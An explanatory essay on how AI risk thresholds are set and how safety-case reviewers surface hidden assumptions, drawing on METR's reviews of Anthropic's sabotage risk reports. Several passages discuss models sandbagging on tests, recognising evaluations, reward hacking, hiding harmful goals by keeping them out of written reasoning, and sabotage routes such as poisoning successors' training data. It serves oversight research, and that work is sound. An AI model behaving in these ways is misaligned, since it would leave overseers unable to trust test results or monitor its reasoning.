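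The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't rely on facts alone when they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". If Rudner is right, a reviewer who signs the claim that Heron gives novices little help has already judged how bad it would be if the claim were false.

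Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of proof suits both uses.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey could answer that being 90 percent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence, and that seems fair. Heather Douglas made a stronger case against Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which concerns choices scientists make before they have any probability to report. She described pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling the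 borderline slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous.

Heron's case also has a borderline result, the attempt that yielded an employee's password. Counting it as a break-in would raise the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate from about 1.5 percent to about 2.4 percent. Whether a reviewer counts it may depend on whether they are more afraid of releasing a dangerous product or of delaying a useful one. A decision-maker who receives only the final number can't see that anyone made this choice.

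The reviewer could report both numbers. That works for one or two choices, but ten yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 versions of the estimate. Reviewers therefore can't follow Jeffrey's advice completely, but it is still worth aiming for because it leaves the biggest value judgement, the threshold, to somebody with the authority to make it. That person should also say how reviewers should treat borderline evidence, or each reviewer will decide privately. OpenAI has at least stated one such policy. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had, because it prefers a false alarm to a missed danger.

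In her later work, Douglas argued that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but can't replace evidence. Bell may ask for longer tests because a break-in would be terrible, but its severity isn't evidence that it is likely.

### How do established industries set their limits?

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has published numerical limits for some risks. It first set out its approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other industries in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). The approach, called the tolerability of risk, divides risks into three regions. Unacceptable risks are ruled out whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Broadly acceptable risks are so low that people regard them as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks lie in between. HSE offers these figures as guidelines for where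 the boundaries fall:

| Risk | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| A worker's death: unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public: unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of either: broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million |
| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more: intolerable | Above 1 in 5,000 |

A company whose risk is in the tolerable region must still reduce that risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under British case law, this means the company has to take a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and would prevent an expected $2 million of harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, since a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. (The law sets no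 exact ratio.) The duty also applies in the broadly acceptable region, so a company can't ignore a cheap precaution just because its risk is already small.

This approach deals with some of what the simple rule leaves out. The upper limits apply whatever the benefits, so a company can't justify a very high risk to one group by pointing to large gains for another. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers because the public has the risk imposed on it. If Novak and Bell's 3 in 10,000 were an annual figure, and the attack would kill at least 50 people, the risk would exceed HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, and Novak's $1 billion of benefits couldn't justify it. HSE warns that this limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, so the comparison with an AI system is only an illustration.

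HSE also distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". A risk is tolerable if society is willing to live with it to gain some benefit, and is confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. Some of the people exposed to it may still object.

Limits on acceptable risk come from politics as much as from science. HSE derived its limit for accidents with 50 deaths from a study of the industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk remaining after improvements was just tolerable. Across the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. They found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, and that few had systematically weighed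 costs against benefits.

Maritime regulators are an exception. They calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because many of its benefits, such as scientific advances, may not appear in a company's revenue.

Even HSE doesn't rely on numerical limits alone. Between 1994 and 1999, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were endangering tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. It is also stricter about new developments than existing ones. It generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's annual risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its usual upper limit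 for the public. This is because refusing permission costs much less than altering existing homes and factories. The same reasoning supports a stricter limit for an AI model before its release than afterwards, when customers have come to depend on it.

### What do AI developers use instead?

AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches the highest of OpenAI's three tiers for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a severe harm, whereas DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. It then considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains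 after safeguards, but doesn't specify a maximum probability.

Capabilities are easier to test than risks. A developer can observe whether a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, but to estimate the risk it must also guess, with few past incidents to learn from, how many attackers will try and how well their targets will defend themselves. But nobody may know how much risk a capability threshold allows. One company's threshold for cyberattacks might permit a 1 in 100 chance of disaster while its threshold for biological weapons permits 1 in 10,000, without anyone intending the difference.

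Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a risk threshold and working back to a capability threshold. Suppose the tolerable chance of a serious break-in with the original Heron is 1 in 1,000 per year. Novak expects ten serious attempts a year, so he could allow each attempt a success rate of about 1 in 10,000. Bell expects a hundred attempts, so she could allow only about 1 in 100,000. The developer then has to work out which test results correspond to these rates.

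The method still relies on uncertain estimates, but it requires them before anyone knows whether the model will pass. The timing matters because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. A fixed limit makes it harder for the company to do so, but also gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not determine them, while estimates remain unreliable.

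A numerical limit also means little unless it's clear which risks it covers. US rocket launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: flying debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which left the permitted total about the same. If an AI developer divided its risks into ten categories and applied the limit meant for the total to each one, it could allow up to ten times as much risk.

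Some developers describe risk in words, such as Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible". One reader might take that to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000. Under Bell's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the first risk would be too high and the second acceptable, so two people could endorse the phrase and disagree about the release. People usually defend such phrases by saying that a number would suggest more knowledge than anybody has. Koessler and colleagues themselves worry that a company could use numbers to give a convenient conclusion a "veneer of plausibility". Publishing a range, with reasons for both ends, would reduce both problems.

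Later proposals have paid more attention to who sets the limits. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". They compare AI with food and medicines, where independent bodies decide how much risk to tolerate. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds for AI, with safety margins for uncertainty.

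### What do current policies require?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a standard for arguments about risk, where a regulator like HSE might set a numerical limit. One of its thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company recommends that any developer whose model crosses this threshold make a "strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee that it will. It also says its risk reports will explain whether it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks.

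One objection is that the company decides for itself which arguments are strong. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that a developer can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if the release matters enough to it. Anthropic partly agrees. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ideally judge which arguments are adequate. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. These reviewers can say that an argument is weak, but that is different from deciding how much risk society should bear. OpenAI also makes the final judgement itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership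 on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

The European Union has a more detailed procedure in its Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a developer to write down in advance how it will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable. For the main risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Estimates of risk are optional. The developer must also explain why using these tiers keeps the risks acceptable, and add a safety margin for problems such as weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people get around.

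The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that states its justification, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The conditions are especially useful to a reviewer because they show what would change the developer's mind.

The Code doesn't fix the level of risk. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, developers choose the level themselves but can't adjust it freely just before a release, because they have to define it beforehand. They can still revise their criteria, though they must record what they changed and why. A developer with a high tolerance for risk could therefore follow the procedure carefully and release a model that a more cautious one would hold back. (Whether a regulator could overrule it is a question about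 legal authority.)

### Absolute risk or marginal risk?

Developers also disagree about whether the limit should apply to a model's absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk the model poses, while marginal risk is only what it adds to existing risk, such as that from other available models.

The case for using marginal risk is that a developer's decision to release a model can change only the risk that model adds. Suppose five rival assistants already help attackers as much as Heron would, the chance of a serious attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, and releasing Heron would raise it by 1 in 100,000. Holding Heron back would prevent only that increase, and customers would lose all of Heron's benefits. The argument is strongest when the rival model is free to download, because nobody can take it back. The European Commission's Code reflects this by exempting a model from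 its security requirements if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download.

Anthropic adds an argument about competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", but the company has since dropped the commitment to do this regardless of its rivals. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in its 2026 policy that this had not happened yet. OpenAI had already moved in a similar direction. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

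The argument for absolute limits is that many small risks can add up to a large one. If each new model is allowed to add 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophe, 50 models could together add about 1 in 200 without any developer breaking the limit. Developers can also use their rivals' releases to justify their own. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers take their competitors' expected models into account, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Two companies might each be right that its own release adds little risk because the other will go ahead, even though they could avoid the risk from both releases if both held back.

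Marginal risk suits some harms better than others. An attacker who already has one good AI assistant gains little from a second, so the risk from misuse may rise only slightly with each new model. But if a model might sabotage its own developer's safety research, a rival's equally dangerous model doesn't reduce that risk. Each developer that uses such a model adds another chance of disaster. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as an AI system escaping human control. They also want the increase stated in absolute numbers, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

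The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice between the two measures. When OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make known biological or chemical weapons, its baseline is the tools available in 2021. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world whose best models are those of 2023. A fixed date separates what AI contributes from what people could do without it, and it stops each new release from making the next one look harmless. These dates help determine when a model has crossed a capability threshold, but not how much risk the company may accept afterwards.

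Developers could report both overall and marginal risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's risk reports cover both, which allows the company to say that the industry's total risk is unacceptable even when its own share is small. thezvi fears that in practice Anthropic will keep pace with its rivals even when a release would be unsafe. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it is confident that other developers are also following its recommendations.

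A developer can control how much risk it adds, but it can't limit the whole industry's total risk. If Anthropic is right about competition, an absolute limit requires a body that can bind every developer. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Regulators would need help, though, because companies know more about their models and governments know more about potential attackers. They would also still need figures for each developer's marginal risk, because a limit on total risk doesn't determine which developer should cut its share.

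## How can reviewers' assumptions be brought into the open?

No matter who sets the limit on risk, reviewers have to judge whether a system stays under it, and their judgements depend on assumptions they may never have written down. Two people can argue about a test result when they actually disagree about what counts as part of the system. Engineers have several ways of recording these assumptions, and in 2025 METR tried one of them on Anthropic.

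### What do reviewers assume?

At least seven kinds of assumption can change a verdict on an AI system. Four of the examples below come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, because the reviewers had to guess much of what DeepMind had assumed.

- The boundary of the system: the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
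- The setting: DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
- The routes to harm: DeepMind seems to have had only misaligned models in mind. The reviewers also considered staff who rely on a model so much that they let safeguards decay, which a later model then exploits.
- The reliability of the tests: Heron's 200 failures mean little if it recognised the tests and held back.
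- Priors: Alexa Pan accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview largely because she already thought misalignment unlikely.
- The threshold: two people can both accept that a risk is "very low" while having very different limits in mind.
- How long the case stays valid: if a Gemini model stays below a warning level, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will too. The reviewers pointed out that the company is actively trying to improve some of the abilities in question, because they make its products more useful.

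### Assumption nodes in GSN

An author who uses Goal Structuring Notation can attach three kinds of side node to a claim or line of argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assumption, marked A, as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Adelard suggests using assumptions to signal uncertainty or to show that someone else is responsible for a question. A justification, marked J, explains why the author chose the claim or line of argument. A context node defines a term, limits the scope of a claim or points to a document.

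A justification node applies only to the element it is attached to, but an assumption or context node applies to the whole argument underneath, so the author doesn't have to repeat it. This keeps diagrams tidy but can mislead a reviewer who reads only one branch. If Heron's developer attaches "attackers will spend no more than two hours on each attempt" to the top-level claim, a specialist who checks only the test results might never see it.

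Context nodes can also be ambiguous. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) found that the definitions then in use allowed several readings. If the developer attaches the context "Heron design document" to its top-level claim, this could mean that the product delivered to customers matches the document, which might be false. It could identify which product the argument is about, which can't be true or false. Or it could tell readers where to find details, and then its effect on the argument depends on what they look up. Novak might approve the case because he thinks the developer has promised that the product matches, while Bell thinks the developer has made no such promise. The 2021 standard says that a contextual statement makes an assertion, but it still allows a context node to be just a reference to a document. An author who means to assert something should therefore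 write it as a claim or an assumption.

The nodes also record only what the author noticed and chose to include. The diagram has no node for a reviewer, so it leaves out her prior and her opinion of the test team.

### Listing the doubts

Eliminative argumentation starts from doubts about a claim. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), based it on Francis Bacon's idea that a claim is justified only to the extent that people have eliminated the reasons for doubting it. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only when someone says which doubt it removes.

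The author looks for counterexamples to each claim, conditions under which each step from evidence to claim would fail, and reasons why each piece of evidence might be wrong. Goodenough and colleagues call reasons of this last kind "undermining" defeaters.

Their example is a medical device with a keypad, and the claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. A conventional diagram supports the claim with two pieces of evidence, a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors, and stops there. Goodenough and colleagues list six doubts about the same evidence:

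1. The experts may have reviewed an old version of the design.
2. Their review process may have been poor.
3. The logs may be inaccurate.
4. There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
5. The users may have been atypical.
6. The conditions of use may have been atypical.

In the example, the first four doubts have been dealt with and the last two have not, which gives a score of 4|6. Goodenough and colleagues care less about the score than about the two remaining doubts, because a decision-maker can ask whether those are worth more work. Both also apply to Heron. Bell's complaint that testers had only two hours per attempt is a doubt about atypical conditions, and if the developer had used this method, its case would probably have listed the complaint before she arrived.

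Goodenough and colleagues admit that the list is never complete and say that authors stop when further doubts no longer seem credible. A shaded circle marks each stopping point. In the keypad example, the argument stops at the claim that the review followed accepted practice. A reader who disagrees with a stopping point can at least see it and ask the authors to continue.

The method relies on the people making the list being good at thinking of doubts. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes confidence as "absence of doubt", but an unimaginative author can quickly run out of doubts. BlackBerry QNX, which makes software for safety-critical systems, describes a partial remedy in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. It asks the engineer writing the case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that her confirmation bias helps her find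 faults. The company is enthusiastic about the results, but this is one firm's account of its own practice.

### Which assumptions would change the conclusion?

A thorough list of doubts about a frontier model could run to hundreds of entries, and most of them wouldn't affect the decision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommends that a developer state which evidence is critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence turned out differently or proved wrong. An author can test assumptions the same way, by supposing that each one is false and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, the assumption is critical.

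How much a safety case depends on an assumption is separate from how doubtful the assumption is. Heron's developer may be unsure whether its customers will mostly be professional programmers, but if the case would hold either way, nobody needs to find out. The developer may be almost certain that the monitoring team will keep its present staff, yet the case could fail if half of them left.

For each assumption the case depends on, the author can then name an event that would void it. "The monitoring team can check every flagged account within a day" fails if the backlog passes 24 hours. "Heron has no access to hacking tools" fails if somebody connects it to one. A useful event is one that a named person will notice, and that person needs the authority to reopen the case. DeepMind's reviewers similarly wanted an explanation of what model behaviour would invalidate the case. *Assessing confidence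 in frontier AI safety cases* suggests research on how to use monitoring data collected after release to update confidence in a case.

Some assumptions that the safety case depends on have no such event. If Heron held back in the tests, there might be no sign of it until after the harm had occurred. The best the developer can do is set a date when the assumption lapses unless a new test supports it.

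### METR's checklist for Anthropic

In August 2025, METR began an official review of a draft report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR received the unredacted draft, but its assessment would also depend on facts about the models that only Anthropic knew. Early in the review, METR therefore sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its conclusions to rely on. It had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

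METR asked whether Anthropic could confirm each of the ten assumptions in the checklist, and requested a short explanation for each. Some concerned hidden abilities. METR wanted to know that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, that the model had no surprising features METR hadn't heard about, and that it didn't do large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next. Others concerned the tests, such as whether anyone had seen the model deliberately perform badly during training, and whether METR's access was good enough to get the model's best performance.

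The most detailed item was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reviewers rely on this text to see what a model is planning. But a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may keep the intentions and just stop writing them down. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not directly trained the reasoning to win human approval and had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception or scheming.

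METR also tried to check the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. After seeing the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to look for misrepresentations. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. By the time METR published its review on 28 October, it had managed to interview one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

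These two checks conflict, because each employee who reads the answers leaves one fewer to interview. One interview also provides very little evidence, particularly as no single employee is likely to know about all ten items.

METR learned more by asking Anthropic for details on five subjects, including how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had first indicated that this pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for more, the company investigated and found evidence that it may not have been. Anthropic then revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in the documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The correction gave METR more reason to suspect that a model could hide bad goals by never writing about them.

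Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic tried to mislead anyone, which makes the episode more worrying for people who want to rely on checklists. Several items covered only "known" reasons for concern, so a developer could honestly confirm an item that was false. The error came to light because someone at Anthropic had to check. Interviews might not have caught it, because an employee who shared the company's belief would have repeated it.

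In response to the other follow-ups, Anthropic supplied evidence about the accuracy of its monitors and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. It said it had received no whistleblower reports that it was breaking its safety policy in ways related to sabotage. It also explained how it had estimated the increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind each model, but METR couldn't directly verify the estimates.

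### A disclosure table for two reviewers

METR's checklist exposed the developer's assumptions, and a disclosure table does the same for reviewers. Before discussing the case, each reviewer takes the assumptions it depends on and writes down how probable she thinks each one is and what would change her mind.

Suppose Novak and Bell review a new version of Heron and agree on four load-bearing assumptions:

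| Assumption | Novak | Bell | Novak would move to Bell's figure if | Bell would move to Novak's figure if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The practice networks were as hard to break into as real ones | 90% | 80% | Testers broke into copies of real networks | Testers still failed with two weeks per attempt |
| Heron did not hold back in the tests | 95% | 70% | Heron's reasoning mentioned being tested | Extra training on break-ins didn't improve its results |
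| No update this year will make Heron much better at break-ins | 95% | 90% | The developer planned to add new tools | The developer agreed to retest before every update |
| The monitoring team will stop misuse in time | 95% | 75% | The team caught fewer than 40 of 50 accounts run by professional hackers | The team caught at least 48 of the 50 |

The first three assumptions together support the claim that Heron will give novices little help. Monitoring is the second line of defence. The release therefore goes badly only if at least one of the first three assumptions fails and monitoring fails too. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the probabilities of the first three and *m* for the probability that monitoring works. If all four are independent, the chance of a bad outcome is

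(1 − *abc*) × (1 − *m*)

For Novak this is (1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95) × 0.05, or about 0.9 percent. For Bell it is (1 − 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90) × 0.25, or about 12.4 percent. The official in charge has said anything below 3 percent is acceptable, so Novak would release Heron and Bell would not.

We can now change one row at a time, giving each reviewer the other's figure:

| Difference resolved | Novak's risk with Bell's figure | Bell's risk with Novak's figure |
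|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Practice networks | 1.4% | 10.8% |
| Holding back | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| Updates | 1.2% | 11.7% |
| Monitoring | 4.7% | 2.5% |

Either reviewer would reverse their verdict if they adopted the other's opinion on monitoring, but not on any other single assumption. Novak and Bell would probably have spent their time on whether Heron held back, since that is the widest gap in the first table and the more interesting question. But even if Bell adopted Novak's opinion on all three of the other assumptions, she would still put the risk at 4.7 percent and refuse. The developer should test the monitoring by asking professional hackers to run 50 accounts and counting how many the team catches. A result between 40 and 47 might not change either reviewer's verdict, but they have agreed in advance what the clearer results would mean.

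The answer depends on the threshold. If the official would tolerate 10 percent, resolving the dispute about holding back would also be enough for Bell to approve. At 15 percent, both reviewers would approve without resolving any of their differences.

It also depends on the assumptions being independent. Suppose Bell accepts that monitoring works 95 percent of the time if Heron was honest in the tests. But she thinks that if Heron held back, it could also help customers disguise what they were doing, and monitoring would work only 75 percent of the time. Her estimate becomes about 8.5 percent, and resolving the dispute about how well monitoring works for an honest Heron no longer changes her verdict. Reviewers should therefore write down which assumptions they expect to fail together. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly says its method for deciding which doubts to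 tackle first could be extended to cover doubts that depend on each other.

### What can't reviewers write down?

Experienced reviewers often notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. Bell may have read hundreds of Heron's transcripts and come away uneasy. If she has to express that unease as four probabilities, she may invent numbers that have little to do with her worry. One remedy is to add a fifth row for "something not listed above", but that row can easily outweigh the others. If Bell puts a 5 percent chance on an unlisted problem that would cause a disaster by itself, her total can't fall below 5 percent, and no experiment on the other four rows will bring it under the official's limit. The table would then at least show that her objection lies outside the developer's argument.

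Confidential evidence is a different problem, because a reviewer may know exactly what she relied on but be forbidden to say. METR could publish its questions to Anthropic but not the answers. It also saw the passages Anthropic removed from the public report, and could tell readers that the removals were marked and, in its opinion, reasonable. At METR's suggestion, the public version disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of how much more effective compute went into Opus 4. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence METR had on this point, but must trust METR about what the evidence showed.

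This work also takes time. METR's review lasted about ten weeks and produced only one interview. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't do this for every assumption, which is a good reason to start by finding the ones the safety case's conclusion depends on most.

Some AI safety researchers argue that gathering enough evidence to convince one well-informed expert is much easier than producing a case that outsiders can audit. An expert who has worked with a model for months can draw on everything she has seen, including her impression of which colleagues are careful. To turn her conviction into an auditable case, she has to state each reason as a claim, find evidence that a stranger can check, and make sure the case has no important errors.

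The gap between what a reviewer believes and what the developer can prove to others is widest when the safety case has to show that a risk is tiny. Bell began with a 20 percent chance that Heron had a hidden fault. Two independent clean audits that each find 90 percent of faults would lower her estimate to about 1 in 400. She might believe that the audits are that good and that independent, but to prove it to someone else, the developer would have to plant many realistic faults and show that the second team finds most of the ones the first team misses.

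The researchers are probably right, and this is a strong reason not to expect auditable cases for very powerful models soon. It is a weaker reason to settle for an expert's private conviction, because the expert who knows a model best usually works for the company that wants to release it. An official who can't check her reasoning can't tell insight from wishful thinking. A disclosure table is a compromise between an auditable case and private conviction. The expert says how confident she is in an assumption and what would change her mind, but doesn't have to prove that the assumption is true.

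Other critics doubt that the format helps people think. Some complain that boxes and arrows impose a false order on questions that researchers barely understand, such as what it would mean for a model to have stable goals. A template may also just preserve whichever distinctions are fashionable when somebody writes it. An airtight case would be just as hard to make in computer security or fraud prevention, so a developer's failure to produce one may be due more to the method than to the model.

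The best reply is that people's intuitions about these questions are often wrong. They tend to discover this when they ask themselves what they are assuming and how sure they are of it, and informal discussion makes it easier to avoid asking. The method also doesn't depend on any particular set of arguments, so researchers can replace a distinction that goes out of date.

The reply gives reasons for writing assumptions down, but doesn't show that doing so answers a conceptual question. Novak and Bell could both put 70 percent on "Heron has no stable harmful goals" while meaning different things by "goals", and the table would record an agreement that doesn't exist. The columns for what would change their minds offer some protection. If Novak names an experiment that Bell considers irrelevant, they have probably found a difference in meaning. If neither can name any experiment, they need to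 clarify the concept before they estimate the claim's probability.

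## What did Anthropic and its outside reviewers agree and disagree about?

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. They are probably the fullest public record of a developer and an outside reviewer arguing over a safety case. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three. By the third, though, it thought Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion, and it agreed largely because of what had happened since the model's release.

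### How does METR rate a case?

METR picks out the main claims in a risk report and gives each one up to three ratings. "Adequacy of information" covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is more confident than it should be. "Agreement" covers whether METR thinks there is strong evidence for the claim, including evidence from outside the report. A claim can therefore score badly for rigor and well for agreement.

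METR also lists its objections one by one and grades them:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- A significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion.
- A critical issue probably does affect the key conclusion.

These grades depend on how a flaw affects the conclusion, not on how bad the flaw is. Suppose Heron's developer lost the records of all 200 break-in attempts, but Bell had seen another laboratory's tests in which Heron failed just as often. Under METR's definitions, the lost records would be a significant issue at most, because Bell would still accept the conclusion. Without the other laboratory's tests, she would call the same gap critical. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews, but the evidence could still have had serious flaws.

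### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Anthropic's pilot report was about sabotage, which the company defined as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". It made three general claims about Opus 4: that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. Anthropic then went through nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or distorting decisions inside a government, and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not completely negligible.

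METR agreed with this conclusion, and agreed that each of the nine routes contributed little risk. It also agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hiding and about goals. Three significant issues remained in the final version of its review:

- Anthropic expected a model with bad goals to give itself away in its written reasoning. METR thought training might have taught the model not to write about such goals, so that it never had to reason about hiding them.
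- Anthropic relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour in artificial scenarios. METR thought Opus 4 might recognise these as tests more easily than Anthropic allowed.
- Anthropic rated how complex the model's actions would have to be on each route to harm, but for some routes it didn't explain the rating. METR pointed out that existing models might manage some kinds of sabotage at a company that took no precautions, so the rating depends on what Anthropic's precautions are.

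Anthropic and METR also disagreed about some minor issues. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people use a weak model less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a model might want to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving and wait for a better opportunity. Anthropic also discussed reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without properly doing it. During training, the reward hacking that Anthropic caught in the model's code had become rarer, and mentions of it in the model's reasoning had declined at the same rate. Anthropic thought the mentions would have declined faster if the model had been learning to conceal its reward hacking. METR didn't think it was obvious what rate to expect in that case. Without an expected rate, nobody can work out a likelihood ratio, so the observation supports very little.

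METR said its main disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence, because earlier models had caused no serious trouble and Opus 4 wasn't very capable. METR seems to have relied a good deal on what it already believed, like Alexa Pan when she later read Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the probability of harm was "very low", but it is hard to say exactly what that means because they didn't agree on a number. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it didn't understand the routes to harm well enough to reach a consensus on a precise probability.

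No one claimed that the risk was acceptable. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they were only describing the risk as they saw it, and that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply they had reached a level of risk set in advance. Of the four questions a reviewer can answer, the agreement covered how large the remaining risk was, but not whether to accept it.

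### The internal review and the decision to publish

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, also reviewed the pilot report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the review. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the report's authors, says that the team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

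The two favourable reviews were not fully independent. METR received a draft of the internal review early in its own work, and both teams commented on successive drafts of the same report. The second endorsement therefore adds support, but less than it seems to, as Kelly argued about peers who influence each other.

METR's questions in 2025 showed what an outsider can add by leading Anthropic to discover that its training had put more pressure on the model's written reasoning than it had first said. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a LessWrong forum post, quotes Anthropic as blaming "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked. Anthropic's own reviewers had access to everything METR saw but had not cleared the matter up. Perhaps METR had to ask how Anthropic trained its models, while the internal reviewers shared the company's assumptions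 about it.

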